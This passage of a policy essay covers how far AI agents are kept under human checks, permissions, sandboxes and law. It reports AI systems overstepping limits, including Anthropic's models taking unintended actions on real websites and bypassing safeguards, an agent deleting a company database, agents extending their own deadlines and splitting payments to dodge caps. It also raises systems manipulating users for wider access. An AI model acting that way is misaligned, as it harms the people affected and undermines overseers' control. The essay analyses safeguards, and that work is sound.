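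On the second, Gwern argued that a tool trained on a fixed dataset can only make its best guess from the data it already has. In one of his examples, a dataset of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could learn little from it about gripping. Language models largely avoided this problem because human writing is full of explanations, proofs and plans that worked. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text, could already write essays and simple programs. Language models' broad ability came mostly from static text, and developers turned them into agents afterwards.

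Gwern's essay now includes a remark that GPT-3 imitated agents surprisingly well, and that learning by imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning. If imitation counts, almost any successful training method would confirm his prediction, which makes it very hard to refute. His summary is closer to what happened. It calls reinforcement learning a "terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to make models' existing skills more reliable, so his argument about intelligence was partly right, but it applied to a later stage of training than he emphasised.

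A developer can train a model with reinforcement learning and still sell it as a text-only chatbot, so the pressure to loosen the limits on systems in use comes mainly from customers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) notes that OpenAI called 2025 the "year of the AI agent", and downloads of action tools have grown quickly since. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one commenter had already concluded in 2023 that Karnofsky deserved credit for foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, but that Gwern was winning the argument because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

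### How long agents work before a person steps in

Gwern also expected people to stop taking part in the process, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build agents, found that 68% of agents in use took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

The 68% comes from the 60 people who answered this question about a live or pilot system, although other papers sometimes quote it alongside the survey's total of 306 responses. With so few answers, the true share among similar systems could be from about 56% to 80%. The researchers recruited respondents partly through their own networks, between April and November 2025, and warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates.

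In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One health-insurance agent, for example, always checks a patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict checks.

Speed mattered less to these teams than Gwern's argument suggests. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 10, including three minutes of human review. The agent already saves 90 minutes, and dropping the review would save only three more. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, by contrast, a person might account for half the delay in each trade, and a rival without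 that person would win.

A company that considers only its own costs should keep a check if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the check catches a mistake, L is the loss it prevents and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs £2 and an agent makes a £100 mistake on 5% of jobs. The check saves £5 a job on average, so it is worth keeping. If a better model makes the mistake on only 0.5% of jobs, the check saves 50p and the company should drop it. But if the mistake would cost £10,000, the check still saves £50 and should stay.

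Better models should therefore lead companies to first drop checks on mistakes that cause small losses, which would often be sensible. But L includes only the company's own losses. When PocketOS's database disappeared, car-rental firms and their customers bore much of the loss. Companies will tend to drop a check too early if other people bear the losses, unless a law or a contract makes the company pay for them.

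*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits on agents to models not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long. If that is the whole explanation, the limits should loosen as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Repeating their survey with 2026 models would be the best test, but they haven't done so.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, without asking for permission or getting advice from a person. In three of the runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This did no harm, but it shows why an agent shouldn't be the only one keeping track of its limits. We can't infer what companies allow from five experimental runs, though.

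People still often help agents, but mostly because the agents need it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. In 76% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, a person helped the work continue, usually by adding information or working out what had gone wrong. A person took over the work in only 0.7%. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This oversight will fade as agents need less help, even if nobody decides to remove it.

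The number of steps an agent can take is a crude measure of risk. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command, so a ten-step limit might not have prevented the deletion. Which steps an agent can take on its own matters more.

### Tools, permissions and approvals

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, advise focusing on three things that people can change now: where and for what a system is used, its affordances, and its permissions. They would prefer to base safeguards on a system's capabilities and tendencies, but researchers don't agree on which ones could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

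If the affordance is an email account, for example, the permissions might let an agent draft messages but not send them. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask first whether the task needs the affordance. If it does, the organisation should consider every action the affordance makes possible and use permissions to block as many dangerous ones as it can. This follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires.

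A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds could give it a browser and an employee's password, which would also let it change prices or read customers' addresses. A narrower tool would accept only an order number and an amount, and ordinary software would reject any refund larger than the original payment. If the software also capped refunds at £1,000 a day and an employee checked the total every two days, the agent could wrongly pay out at most £2,000 before someone noticed, whatever caused the mistake. The software has to limit the daily total as well as each payment, because an agent might split a large payment into small ones, as Llama did in the simulated bank.

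Each kind of limit makes the agent less useful in some way:

| Limit | What it helps prevent | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Direct changes and deletions | A person has to carry out every change |
| A narrow tool in place of a browser | Actions that nobody planned for | Engineers have to build each tool, and unusual requests fail |
| Only the permissions a task needs | Damage to unrelated accounts and data | Someone has to keep permissions up to date, and work stops when one is missing |
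| Approval before irreversible steps | Mistakes that the reviewer notices | The agent waits, and reviewers get tired |
| A delay before a step becomes final | Losses that someone notices in time | Legitimate changes take longer |
| No internet access | Contact with outsiders and instructions hidden in web pages | The agent can't look up current information or use online services |

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use several of these limits. One team's agent investigates faults but can only write a report for an engineer. Another team gives its agent the same access as the employee using it. That is simple to manage, but it falls short of least privilege if the employee has powers that the task doesn't need. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. An agent that can read customer records and send messages could leak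 the records.

An organisation that limits an AI agent's tools one by one can overlook some of what each tool lets the agent do. Khoo and colleagues, at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, point out that a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can let an agent read proposed changes and add code of its own. They recommend that organisations list the actions an agent can take, such as making payments or publishing official statements, and set controls for each action. This also saves work, because search tools that do the same thing can share one set of controls.

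Approvals are hard to get right. If an agent asks about 200 commands a day and each takes 15 seconds to consider, its user spends 50 minutes on approvals and will probably start clicking without reading. If it asks only about the four that can't be undone, the user spends one minute. Anthropic recognises that constant requests cause fatigue, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Its coding agent, Claude Code, can instead work inside a boundary that restricts which files and network addresses it can reach, so the user doesn't have to approve every step.

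Software enforces that boundary, so it doesn't depend on the model obeying a written instruction. The boundary can still be too wide. Exame notes that permission to connect to a website covers the whole site, not just the operation the company had in mind. An agent given access to a site to download documents might also be able to upload documents to it.

### The pressure to widen access

The playbook's advice works only if people keep following it for a long time, and Stix and colleagues are pessimistic that they will. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important work, with wider affordances and permissions. They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. People who want to rely on limits largely agree with Gwern on these points.

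Gwern gives a military example. American officials had insisted that a person would always decide whether a drone fired, but he writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. If he is right, limits are least likely to last where a rival might gain an advantage by dropping them, even though mistakes there can be among the most harmful.

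Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Either harmful goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so preventing harmful goals wouldn't be enough. They conclude that society is very likely to face such a threat eventually and would then have to hold it off indefinitely.

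That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one within a century. But if people learned from near misses and halved the yearly risk every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. The playbook doesn't estimate the risk, so it doesn't show which case is more realistic. Its case for limits holds in both, because limits would be worth having at either level of risk.

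### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Developers can also tighten limits. In October 2026, Anthropic extended an existing cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The cutoff will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

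The company lost information as a result, because it stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline, and an offline test can't fully show how a model behaves on the live web. But the cutoff applies only to tests, not to the agents the company sells, so it probably drives away few customers. A company under competitive pressure would find this limit much easier to keep than a limit on its main product.

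Anthropic made other changes that could allow it to restore access. It had already built a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company also updated its web tools to block unsafe behaviour, and The Tribune reports that the updated tools blocked every known case in tests. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because engineers can design for failures they already know about. A better test would use new cases from people who hadn't seen the safeguards.

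Anthropic is also repairing or removing training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. It evidently doesn't want to rely only on changing what models learn to do, or only on the cutoff, which limits what they can reach.

### What the law limits

The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies systems by their use. It bans some uses and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, decide who gets public benefits or help to run critical infrastructure. The same language model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes. This fits the view that use and institutions determine the harm. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision, so classification depends partly on the effect of a system's output.

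Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products or their safety components, according to another law firm, VdA. The amendments keep the approach based on use and extend it with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes.

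One of the postponed duties is that people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may use it and when. He surveyed 40 sets of AI rules in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system.

A stop button would help with some harms much more than others. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents, and by their classification nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where the system could in principle have been stopped, agents and systems that caused physical harm mostly lacked the technical means. For informational and economic harms, the missing element was mostly a person or institution with the authority to stop the system. For example, someone claiming benefits can't order an agency to switch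 off its classifier, even though switching it off is technically easy.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, began to apply in August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold uses computing power as a rough measure of capability, and it is the part of the law closest to the view that capability matters most. But the European Commission can also designate other models, and can consider their autonomy and the tools they can use when deciding.

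The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and Stix and colleagues observe that its account of that risk focuses on capabilities and tendencies. The Code also counts affordances as a source of risk, including the level of human oversight and access to tools, computing power and physical systems. Developers who follow it therefore have to consider what a model could do with tools, but it doesn't set a general limit on which tools customers may connect. ComplexDiscovery reported in July that the EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

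This arrangement leaves a gap, because a model's developer can't foresee every tool that customers will connect, and a company that connects them has high-risk duties only if its use is on the list. If a European firm had an accident like PocketOS's, those duties probably wouldn't apply even after 2027, because maintaining a car-rental database isn't a listed use. Ordinary contracts and liability law would have to cover such an accident instead.

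The United States has no general federal law on stopping AI systems, but its government has restricted access to them in an emergency. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez writes that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order applied regardless of how people used the models, so it treated the models' capability as the danger. The company restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method. The limit lasted less than three weeks and also shut out people using the models to defend computer systems.
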